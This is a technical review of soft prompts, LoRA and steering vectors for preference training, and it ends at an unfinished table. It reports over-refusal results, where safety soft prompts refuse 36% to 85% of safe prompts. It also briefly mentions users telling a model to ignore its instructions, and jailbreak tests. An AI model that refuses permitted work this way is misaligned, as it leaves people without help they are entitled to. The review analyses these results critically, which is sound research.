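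If all four answers get the same score, the group provides no training signal. That would often happen if the base model almost never wrote a short answer, which is another reason to start the reader's soft prompt from her written instruction. Xu and colleagues also started from written text. They trained a pool of soft prompts and gave an extra reward when a classifier could tell which prompt had produced an answer, because they wanted varied approaches. They left out the KL penalty for the same reason.

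The penalty may matter less for modules in general. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), a LoRA module trained without the penalty won 48.2% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while a fully fine-tuned model trained with a version of the penalty won 46.7%. But a win rate measures the quality of answers on a test set, and a model can win comparisons while drifting in ways the test doesn't cover.

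When no program can judge the answers, training needs a reward model, which can also be a LoRA module on the same base. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attached LoRA to the attention matrices of a frozen model and trained it on preference pairs. They trained less than 0.1% of the large model's parameters, and the resulting reward models predicted people's choices about as well as reward models with all parameters trained. They then trained more LoRA modules for the policy and for a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect.

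Sharing a base saves the most memory in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that needs four models: a policy, a reference, a reward model and a value model. Santacroce and colleagues replaced these with one base and two sets of LoRA matrices. They first trained the base both to write answers and to score them, so it could serve as the reference and the reward model with LoRA turned off. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the memory for the models from 53.2 gigabytes with ordinary LoRA to 15.9. They used the freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

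When the policy and the value model used the same LoRA matrices, the average win rate fell from 55.5% to 46.5%. The setup with one base and several modules also did worse than ordinary LoRA on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide describes a similar setup but labels it experimental.

### Training without a reference

A penalty for drifting may be a handicap when the preference is for something the base model would hardly ever write. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, make this argument and propose an objective without the penalty, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). They used it to train three kinds of small addition:

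- A steering vector is a single trained vector that the software adds to the model's internal vectors at one layer, multiplied by a strength α. It has as many entries as one soft token.
- LoRA works as before, except that α now varies and can be negative.
- LoReFT, a representation edit, changes the internal vectors of the prompt's tokens, but only along a few trained directions.

The training pairs consist of a normal answer y and an answer y_c that brings in a concept, such as terms related to apple trees. There were 72 pairs per concept, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers with the concept. With the addition on at a positive strength, RePS computes:

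Δ⁺ = β⁺ × (log p(y_c|x) / length of y_c) − (log p(y|x) / length of y)

Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating the sum. The weight β⁺ is the log-probability that the unmodified model gives to y minus the one it gives to y_c, with a minimum of 1. If the unmodified model gives the normal answer a log-probability of −60 and the apple-tree answer −75, β⁺ is 15. With answers of equal length, training then raises the log-probability of the apple-tree answer 15 times as strongly as it lowers that of the normal one. So this "reference-free" method still uses the unmodified model to set a weight, but not to keep the policy close to it.

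The second half of the objective makes the normal answer the preferred one and applies the addition in reverse. A steering vector then removes the part of the internal vector that points along it, while LoRA and LoReFT use negative strengths. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where Δ⁻ is the reversed version of Δ⁺. The same trained vector can therefore add a concept, such as flattery, or suppress it.

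Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards concepts. An AI judge scores how well each answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and these three scores are combined into a single score between 0 and 2. Ordinary training means training the same addition to imitate the answers that contain the concept. The Gemma 2 columns show results on the first of two sets of 500 concepts for each model, and the Gemma 3 columns show results on 100 concepts.

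| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, ordinary training | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
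| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS usually beat ordinary training, but only barely for steering vectors and LoRA in the larger models. A written prompt easily outperformed the trained modules in every model except the smallest. The low LoRA scores are weak evidence about LoRA in general, since these modules had rank 4 and covered only four layers. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a more thorough search for settings might improve the scores.

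BiPO, an earlier method that also trains in both directions but keeps a reference model, did far worse than RePS. Its steering vectors scored 0.199 on the 2B model and 0.217 on the 9B model. This is consistent with the argument against the penalty but doesn't prove it, because RePS also changed the length correction, the weighting and the reversed half of the loss.

Written prompts were also better at suppressing a concept when the user didn't try to override them. On the 27B model they scored 1.258, and a RePS steering vector scored 1.031. But in a test on a separate set of 20 rules, where the user told the model to ignore its instructions, the vector scored 0.734 and the prompt scored 0.275 at best. Users can't argue against a vector inside the model as they can against a sentence in the context. That protection matters little to someone who wants fewer compliments, but it could matter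 a great deal for a safety standard.

### Steering only the prompt

A steering vector normally acts on every token, including those the model writes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that this badly damages other abilities. They steered Qwen2.5-32B towards various concepts while it solved school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.0% without steering to 6.9% with a vector trained on preference pairs and applied at every token.

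Their alternative, the prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), changes only a few tokens of the prompt. Changing the first two and the last two was enough. The model then writes its answer without further intervention, and the vector acts through the keys and values stored for those four tokens. PrOSV is therefore related to the prefix, but it alters existing keys and values instead of adding new ones.

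Bao and colleagues also trained the strength together with the direction. With earlier methods, engineers had to search for a good strength after training by generating hundreds of answers for each vector. In the new method, the strength starts fairly large and has a higher learning rate than the direction. Engineers need to tune these settings only once for each layer of a model.

On AxBench, PrOSV with preference training scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. RePS vectors scored 0.756, 0.892 and 0.947 on the same models, and the written prompt scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. On the Qwen model, PrOSV's trained vector scored slightly higher than the prompt.

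Qwen with PrOSV got 79.2% of the mathematics problems right, far more than 6.9% but less than the 93.4% it got with a written prompt for the same concepts. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long. Over that distance, altering four tokens had less effect in the two Gemma models, where PrOSV's steering scores were lower than those of vectors that act on every token. On Qwen, PrOSV scored higher than those vectors, 1.08 against 0.90, but the written prompt scored 1.47.

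## How much can a soft prompt do on its own?

A soft prompt can influence a model only through attention. The user's tokens attend to the prompt's keys and values, and the rest of the computation runs on the frozen weights. Some of the soft prompt's limits therefore follow from the attention formula alone.

### Why long texts weaken a soft prompt

A soft prompt, like a prefix, takes a share λ of the attention in each head. It scales the usual output by 1 − λ and adds a bias vector made only from its own values. Within any one layer, it can't change how a token divides its remaining attention among the user's words, so if "draft" got twice as much attention as "long" before the soft prompt was added, it still does afterward.

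The share λ depends on the matching scores:

λ = S_P / (S_P + S_X)

S_P is the sum of e^score over the soft tokens, and S_X is the same sum over the actual text, including the answer so far. As the text grows, S_X grows and λ shrinks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that this trade-off is the main reason prefixes do badly on current models. The table shows this trade-off for 10 soft tokens, assuming that all the actual tokens have the same score.

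| Length of text | λ if soft tokens have that score too | λ if their scores are 4.7 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens | 10% | 92% |
| 990 tokens | 1% | 53% |
| 9,990 tokens | 0.1% | 10% |

Training can raise the soft prompt's attention scores, but a prompt that still has an effect after 10,000 tokens would then dominate a short question. Real scores vary with the query, so training can reduce this problem by making the soft prompt's keys match some tokens' queries much better than others. Adding soft tokens also raises λ, with the same risk for short questions.

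The reader's preference suits a soft prompt because compliments come at the start of an answer and her questions are usually short. If she pastes her whole report into the chat, the soft prompt will probably have less influence.

### Two examples that no soft prompt can memorise

One might expect a long enough soft prompt to fit any small set of examples. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that this is false for a transformer with a single layer. Their counterexample has two inputs of two tokens each, [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], which end in the same token. The task is to output one given vector at x₀ in the first example and another in the second. The argument runs as follows:

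1. The token x₀ has the same query in both examples, and the soft prompt has the same keys and values. Attention to the soft prompt alone therefore gives the same vector v both times.
2. After the attention step, the vector at x₀ is x₀ + (1 − λ)a + λv, where a is the usual attention output. Both a and λ can differ between the examples.
3. This sum has to equal some vector t that the feed-forward network turns into the required output. Rearranging shows that v must be a positive combination of t − x₀ and −a. Each example thus confines v to a wedge of directions.
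4. One can choose x₁ and x₂ so that the two wedges don't overlap. Then no v satisfies both examples. A longer soft prompt only produces a different v, so extra length doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the feed-forward network can produce the required outputs, and that the two inputs are still distinct after attention. The width of the vectors must also be at least two more than the number of dimensions spanned by the possible vectors t − x₀. If the feed-forward weights are small enough to make the feed-forward step reversible, a width of four is enough. The proof leaves out the normalisation steps of a real transformer.

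Wang and colleagues checked the result on three such datasets with vectors of width 10. Adding soft tokens stopped reducing the error past a certain prompt length, but rank-2 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices brought the error below 10⁻¹⁰. LoRA can do this because the feed-forward network acts after the two examples have become different vectors, so it can treat each one separately.

The paper left extending this construction to several layers as an open problem. The theorem also concerns exact output vectors, while DPO only needs one answer to become more likely relative to another. It therefore doesn't rule out any particular preference for a 32-layer model. But it does show that making a soft prompt longer can't always overcome its limits, and that LoRA doesn't have those limits in the same setting.

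### Are fixed attention patterns to blame?

Within a single layer, a prefix can't redistribute attention among the user's tokens. An older explanation for the weak results of prefixes is based on this restriction. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the explanation to 2023 work by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, and argues that it fails for deep models. The bias that a prefix adds in the first layer changes the vectors from which the second layer computes its queries and keys, so attention among the user's tokens can change from the second layer on.

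To test this, Wang, Chen and colleagues removed the prefix from the final layer's attention weights, rescaled the rest, and found that the patterns clearly differed from the original model's. They also measured how similar Qwen2.5-3B's internal vectors were to those of the unmodified model, on a scale where 1 means identical. LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. The prefix altered the model far more than LoRA did but still performed worse. After training on one example per category, Llama 2 7B sorted 61.3% of Wikipedia abstracts correctly with a prefix and 90.1% with LoRA.

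This is reasonable evidence against the older explanation but weaker evidence for dilution. The attention maps come from single examples, and the similarity scores describe a layer's output, not its attention. Some of the change may also come from the prefix's starting values, since a prefix can't start out neutral. The prefixes may also have learned too slowly. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.00002, whereas Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts at 0.3 with a different optimiser.

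Wang, Chen and colleagues also built a module that avoids the trade-off. It adds φ(q)M to the usual output, where M is a trained matrix and φ is a simple non-linear function of the query, so the module no longer takes attention away from the text. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, rose by 4.66 points with this module and 3.52 with LoRA. However, the test did not include an ordinary prefix, and a trained matrix can express more than a prefix can, so the gain may come as much from that flexibility as from avoiding the trade-off.

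### From T5 to one shared vector

In an early study from 2021, Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on T5, a family of Google models, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did much worse than full fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single soft token gave strong results, while most smaller models needed more. Using more than 20 tokens helped only slightly at any model size.

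Most of these tasks require choosing between a few labels, which is much easier than changing the style of a whole answer. T5 also differs from a model like Llama in that every token in its encoder can attend to every other, so the soft tokens can adapt to the question.

In *Aligner*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried something closer to a preference. They trained one vector of 4,096 entries, shared by nearly all the layers of Llama 2 7B, and gates like those in LLaMA-Adapter, for a total of about 5,000 numbers. Each layer's frozen matrices turn the shared vector into a key and a value.

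The model computes attention to this vector separately from attention to the text. Because there is only one vector, its weight is always 1, so each layer adds the same bias to every token, however long the text is. This avoids dilution and makes Aligner more like a steering vector spread over many layers than like a soft prompt.

Zhou and colleagues used DPO on 160,000 samples from a safety comparison dataset, leaving out pairs in which both answers were unsafe. With GPT-4 as judge, Aligner did about as well as LoRA, though results varied by type of harm. The paper lists LoRA at 4.2 million parameters, about 800 times as many as Aligner, but its appendix also mentions a smaller rank-4 version for this test.

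The Aligner paper also tests ordinary prompt tuning, the only other method that can work with a single vector, but many attempts produced no meaningful responses. The paper doesn't describe the settings, so a poor learning rate or starting point could be responsible. Still, Aligner's success can't count as a success for soft prompts, because the same researchers couldn't get soft prompts to work.

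GPT-4's verdicts are also weak evidence that two methods are equal. Zhou and colleagues say that its judgements vary too much between versions, and Aligner came out ahead in all their tests with the 7-billion-parameter model when GPT-3.5 was the judge. On a separate set of 80 general questions judged by GPT-4, one-vector Aligner had 20 wins, 26 losses and 34 ties against LoRA, which is compatible with no difference. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it had 16 wins, 31 losses and 33 ties, which is harder to attribute to chance. One vector seems to capture much of what LoRA learns in such training, but probably not all of it.

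### Safety soft prompts on a phone

The most detailed recent test of real soft prompts concerns safety. Developers often pair a chatbot with a guard model, which checks each answer and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal, but running two models is a heavy load for a phone. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained 100 soft tokens to make a single frozen model behave like the pair. They tested this on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, storing the weights as 4-bit numbers.

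Their method is distillation, in which one system learns to imitate another. It needs prompts but no preference pairs, because the guard model does the judging:

1. The frozen model answers a prompt without the soft prompt.
2. The guard model estimates the probability α that this answer is safe.
3. With the soft prompt in place, the software computes the log-probability of the same answer and that of a fixed refusal.
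4. Training raises the log-probability of the answer with weight α and that of the refusal with weight 1 − α. It stops pushing on either one when its probability reaches α or 1 − α respectively.

This loss comes from the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the distance between the imitation and the original pair is D, the average of any score between −1 and 1 differs between them by at most 2D. This guarantee is weak if D is still large after training. Training uses log-probabilities rather than minimising D directly, because they are easier to optimise. A variant of the method minimises the KL divergence instead.

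#### How much safer the models became

Alfarra and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and tested on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. They used a larger guard model to count the safe answers. The unmodified 1-billion-parameter Llama answered safely 71% of the time, and 99% when paired with its guard. The soft prompt raised the safety of the 3-billion-parameter Llama and of Gemma 2 2B by about 20%. On a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training, the soft prompt raised the larger Llama's share of safe answers from 37% to 77%. The soft prompt added about 9% to the computation per token, while the guard added 39%.

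The size of the gain depends heavily on which guard model measures it. The guard models for training and testing both came from Meta's Llama Guard family. By the ratings of Granite Guardian, a guard model from a different family, the 1-billion-parameter model was safe in 92.25% of cases without the soft prompt and 98.25% with it, and the 3-billion-parameter model went from 95.75% to 98.5%. The soft prompt helped by either measure, but a large part of the 20% gain may reflect Llama Guard's particular criteria for unsafe content.

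They also trained versions with 10, 50, 150 and 200 soft tokens on the larger Llama model. Safety improved as the prompt got longer, both on HarmBench and on a set of jailbreaks. This differs from the T5 results, where little changed after 20 tokens. Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones may need more capacity than choosing a label. But extra tokens also take a larger share of attention, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

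Soft prompts beat LoRA at all seven learning rates tested, sometimes by more than 20 points. However, LoRA was restricted to the same number of parameters, which limited it to rank 2 or 3. The result favours soft prompts when very few parameters are trained, but it is weak evidence about LoRA at its usual size.

#### What the safety cost

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The instruction and mathematics scores come from runs on an actual phone.

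| Version | Instructions followed | School mathematics | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.3% |
| Frozen model with guard | not reported | not reported | 35.9% |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 65.4% | 48.5% | 36.1% |
| Soft prompt, KL divergence | 67.7% | 45.1% | 84.6% |

The total variation version loses about 4 points on each ability test and refuses about as many safe prompts as the pair it imitates, so it copied the guard's excess caution along with its protection. The KL version refuses more than four in five safe prompts, which makes it unfit for use. The paper nevertheless names both versions as the best compromises, based on the ability tests. Those tests couldn't reveal the excessive refusals, presumably because school mathematics questions don't resemble dangerous requests. The KL loss never stops pushing towards refusal, which may be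 why that version refuses so many safe prompts.

#### The trouble with reinforcement learning

For comparison, Alfarra and colleagues trained soft prompts with PPO, using the guard's safety estimate minus the usual KL penalty as the reward. Even a moderate penalty stalled learning when the reference model included the random starting soft prompt. With the plain base model as the reference, training was stable only if the penalty was so small that it had almost no effect.

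Starting from models with untrained soft prompts, PPO raised the share of safe answers from 49.75% to 75% on the smaller Llama model and from 46.25% to 71.5% on the larger one. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, scores 71% without any module. The untrained soft prompt's random vectors therefore lowered its score by about 21 points, and PPO brought it to only 4 points above the plain model. The learning rates for PPO were also hundreds of times lower than those for distillation, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

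### Written rules from twenty pairs

The obvious alternative to a soft prompt is a better written prompt. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had language models write one from preference pairs. One model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The software merges duplicates and tests the rules on other pairs. Another model then turns the best rules into a specification, a system prompt of 150 to 300 words.

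They compared these specifications with DPO on 1,000 pairs, using a rank-32 LoRA module on Qwen2.5-32B. Across seven datasets, on subjects from computer code to psychotherapy, another language model preferred the answers written under the specification in 58% to 83% of comparisons, with an average of 75%.

The specifications' advantage over DPO shrinks when each method is compared with the unmodified model. The specifications won 70% of these comparisons on average, and DPO won 71%. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, DPO did better than the specification against the unmodified model (71% versus 66%) but lost to the specification 83% of the time. Krishnan and colleagues found such circular judgments in 13% to 25% of individual prompts, which is a reason to doubt the judge, and they had no people rate the answers. They also tried only one set of DPO settings. The results suggest that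 a specification written by a good writer from 20 pairs performed roughly as well as a module trained on 1,000.

The exception was a dataset of preferences about general helpfulness, which covers every kind of request. There the specification won 55% of comparisons against the unmodified model, close to chance, while DPO won 70%. A second judge preferred DPO to the specification in 71% of comparisons. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that specifications work when the preference fits into a few explicit rules.

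The study didn't include soft prompts, so we can only compare them with specifications indirectly. For a preference that someone can put into words, a specification is easier to obtain, correct and give to another model. A soft prompt might do better with preferences that people can recognise but not describe, since its vectors don't have to correspond to words. The general helpfulness data would be a good test of this, but the results on that data come from LoRA. A developer can also combine the two methods by initialising the soft prompt with the specification's embeddings.

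### Does a soft prompt add anything new?

One hypothesis is that soft prompts can make a frozen model's occasional behaviour frequent, but fail when the model almost never produces the behaviour. This is a testable version of the common claim that a soft prompt selects behaviour the model already has and can't add any. No experiment could refute the common claim taken literally, because a language model gives every possible text some probability.

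Some of the T5 results fit this version well. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, with special markers around each piece. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on models fresh from that training, several mid-sized ones never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and scored zero. They copied parts of the question or returned nothing. Training the models' own weights further on ordinary text largely solved the problem. The 11-billion-parameter model did well even without this extra training.

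*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* also proves a positive result: there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. The proof divides inputs and outputs into a fine grid, so that only finitely many functions remain. It then builds a network that contains all of them and uses the soft prompt as an index number. The prompt only selects a function, but the list is so long that selecting one is hardly different from learning it. How much a soft prompt can do therefore depends on what the frozen weights contain.

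Mathematics is a harder test than style. Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts with reinforcement learning and compared the results with the same kind of training on all the weights. They measured the average accuracy over four answers and how often at least one of the four was right. The table gives their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500).

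| Measure | Frozen model | Trained soft prompts | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, average accuracy | 59.7% | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| GSM8K, at least one of four right | 90.6% | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| MATH-500, average accuracy | 30.0% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| MATH-500, at least one of four right | 52.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

On the school problems, the frozen model already solved nine in ten within four attempts. The soft prompts mostly made it succeed more regularly, as the selection account predicts. On the harder problems, they also raised the share with at least one correct answer by 17 points. That could be a new ability, or one the frozen model already had but used too rarely to show up in four attempts. Part of the gain comes from variety, since each problem got two answers from each of two different soft prompts.

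Training all the weights gave higher average accuracy on both tests than soft prompts did, and the gap on MATH-500 grew with model size, from about 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 9 at 4 billion and 24 at 8 billion. This is the reverse of the T5 trend. Three models from two generations don't establish a general rule, but they show that scale alone doesn't make soft prompts equal to full training. Soft prompts did use only a third to a sixth of the GPU time.

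Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Aligner on mathematics. One vector had come close to LoRA on style and safety, but on mathematics Aligner fell short of the other methods when it had few vectors. It caught up with LLaMA-Adapter only at about 300 vectors, when it had as many parameters. The researchers take this as evidence that models handle form separately from reasoning. A simpler explanation is that mathematics needs more trained parameters than tone does, and that enough vectors can supply them.

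A soft prompt is therefore best suited to preferences that apply to nearly every answer and the model can already satisfy, such as length, tone, format or a readiness to refuse. It is poorly suited to teaching new facts or skills. It is also risky for a preference that must still hold late in a long document, or one that requires different behaviour in similar-looking situations, as the wrongly refused safe prompts show.

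Before training anything, the reader can quickly test her own case by asking the frozen model the same question 20 times without any instruction. If a few of the answers are short and free of compliments, the model already produces the behavior that a soft prompt would need to make more frequent. If none are, she can repeat the test with her written instruction in place, since training can start from that instruction.

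## How does an adapter compare with full fine-tuning in quality and cost?

Full fine-tuning can make any change to a weight matrix that LoRA can, so with perfect training it would always fit the data at least as well. When LoRA falls behind, either its matrices are too small to represent the changes needed to fit the data, or training has found poor values for them. Raising the rank enlarges the matrices but doesn't fix poor training. Many published comparisons don't separate these two causes, which explains much of their disagreement.

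### Early tests on preference data

In 2023, reinforcement learning on human preferences was too expensive for most university labs. The AlpacaFarm software needed eight Nvidia A100 processors to train all of LLaMA 7B with PPO. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* describes how a University of Massachusetts group ran PPO on two A100s by training rank-8 LoRA matrices, which amounted to 0.2% of the model's parameters. After 10 hours of training, the LoRA model won 47.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. The fully fine-tuned model released by AlpacaFarm's developers won 46.7%, and the model both runs started from won 37%.

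The group couldn't run full fine-tuning themselves because they had no eight-processor machine. Their LoRA run was also two and a half times as long as the run that produced the released model, although AlpacaFarm's developers had chosen the shorter length because it gave good results. Setting α to 1 instead of 64 lowered LoRA's win rate by about 6 points, a far larger effect than that of choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

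Sidahmed and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro models with both adapters and full fine-tuning in 2024. Their six datasets covered harmless replies, helpful replies, summaries of Reddit posts, summaries of chat messages, operating an Android phone, and questions about images. The table shows reinforcement learning results on the five text datasets for the largest PaLM 2 model they trained. A still larger model judged the answers, either by comparing them with a baseline's answers or by marking each one as harmless or correct.

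| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 75.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Helpful replies | 50% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 50% | 87.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Message summaries | 50% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Phone control | 77.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

LoRA at rank 16 came within 2 points of full fine-tuning or beat it. Rank 1 did well on harmless replies but produced only about 60% of the gain on helpful ones and none on phone control. The paper's main comparison slightly overstates LoRA's quality because it uses the best rank for each dataset. The researchers also checked the judge against human ratings on only 50 samples, so differences of a point or two mean little.

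The reward models depended less on rank. On four datasets, even at rank 1, their accuracy was within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning. Base model size mattered more for the policies. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, LoRA won 31.7% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, compared with 48.4% for full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), John Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition and kept the best, so that a badly chosen learning rate wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. Many later papers take their settings from this work.

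The supervised training experiments, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, used one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. They measured loss, which is less noisy than scores for sampled answers. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed almost the same learning curve. Lower-rank LoRA followed it at first, then fell behind and kept learning more slowly. The lower the rank, the earlier it fell behind.

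From these experiments, Thinking Machines Lab derive two conditions for parity:

1. LoRA has to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the model's parameters.
2. The module must have more trainable numbers than the data have information to teach.

One comparison that supports the first condition used adapters of nearly equal size on Llama 3.1 8B. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone trains 0.25 billion numbers, and a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices alone trains 0.24 billion. The feed-forward adapter did better, and adding attention matrices to it did not improve the results further. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in 2021, as did both of the early preference studies above, so those studies may understate what LoRA can do.

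#### A learning rate ten times as high

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, for both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to results from 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. The factor seems closer to 15 for very short runs of perhaps 100 steps. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to matrix A have almost no effect at first, and the module learns faster as B grows.

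The best learning rate hardly depended on the rank, changing by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. This is because W + (α/r)BA divides BA by the rank r. BA is the sum of r products, each of a column of B and a row of A, and each product receives the same expected update in the first training step. Dividing the sum by r gives an average, so the expected size of the update does not depend on r.

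Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α. With a width of 4,096 and their α of 32, that formula gives 64 instead of 10.

#### Large batches

Large batches, meaning many examples per training step, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between LoRA's higher loss and that of full fine-tuning widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to train than one matrix. This problem is easy to avoid, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. Someone training on a few hundred of the reader's preference pairs would have little reason to use large batches.

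### One bit per answer

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. They had expected this because of an argument about information.

Methods such as GRPO change the probability of an answer in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average for its group. The direction of the change depends only on the model and an answer the model wrote, so the advantage is the only source of information about what earns a reward. If the advantage can take B different values, one answer provides at most log₂ B bits of this information, or about one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

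Their experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Each answer's reward provides at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million numbers, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per number. The adapter can therefore store nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could provide. Supervised training provides up to about one bit per token, so a worked answer of 1,000 tokens can provide as much information as 1,000 rewards.

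A choice between two answers also carries at most one bit of information. 1,000 preference pairs from the reader therefore contain at most 1,000 bits about which answers she prefers, while even a 10-token soft prompt has 40,960 numbers. This argument applies only partly to DPO, because when other people or other models wrote the answers, the model can also learn their unfamiliar wording during training.

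Having enough numbers also doesn't guarantee that some setting of them produces the right behaviour. In the single-layer counterexample for soft prompts, a prompt of any length fails on two examples. The argument explains why rank 1 could be enough, but only experiments can show that it is.

Thinking Machines Lab's own experiments rewarded correct answers to math problems, not responses that people preferred. The lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on school and competition problems and Qwen3 8B on a larger, harder collection. A program that checks math answers is almost never wrong, but a reward model only approximates human preferences, and training can exploit its errors. In Google's results, rank-1 adapters scored 5 points below full fine-tuning on helpful replies, though they were applied only to the attention layers and the learning rates may not have suited them.

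### Is rank 1 really enough?

Two later studies of mathematics rewards seem to contradict Thinking Machines Lab, one about very low ranks and the other about very high ones.

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (December 2025) compared more than 12 methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. They trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The model averaged 40.5% on six mathematics tests before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning and 42.5% after rank-32 LoRA. Rank-1 LoRA left the average at 40.5%. They conclude that this kind of training needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

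The numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Full fine-tuning gained only about 4 points, so the methods are hard to tell apart. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, so differences of a point or more may be due to chance. The averages also don't equal the plain mean of the six test scores the paper lists, which would put the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA both at 36.6%, rank 1 at 34.5% and full fine-tuning at 38.8%.

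A bigger problem is that every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001. If LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, no single rate can suit both. Yin and colleagues did try other rates for LoRA, but only lower ones. A low rate can greatly reduce LoRA's score. On the GLUE language tests, He and colleagues measured an average LoRA score of 55.2 at the lowest rate they tried and 79.7 at 0.0001.

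In November 2026, Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, reported nearly the opposite pattern. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% in the corresponding run, so rank 1 was again sufficient. At rank 128 and above, the model failed almost completely. A lack of capacity can't be the cause, because the modules at those ranks had the most capacity. Full fine-tuning also has far more trainable parameters than any of them and did not collapse.

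Kazakov and Javat tried larger batches, which average out more of the noise in each step, but the score at rank 64 fell from 73.1% with 64 problems per batch to 8.7% with 128. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same results. Larger batches also meant fewer training steps, since each run went through the problems only once, but rank 8 still scored 64.0% with batches of 128.

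The collapse may nevertheless come from the training settings. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate, schedule and α for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning these for each rank could change where collapse occurs. With a constant learning rate, every method in their setup had collapsed at once, so they warmed the rate up and then lowered it gradually. This suggests that the rate was close to the highest at which training would remain stable. They also report that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 on the same base model.

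The main differences between the three setups are these:

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Yin and colleagues | Kazakov and Javat |
|---|---|---|---|
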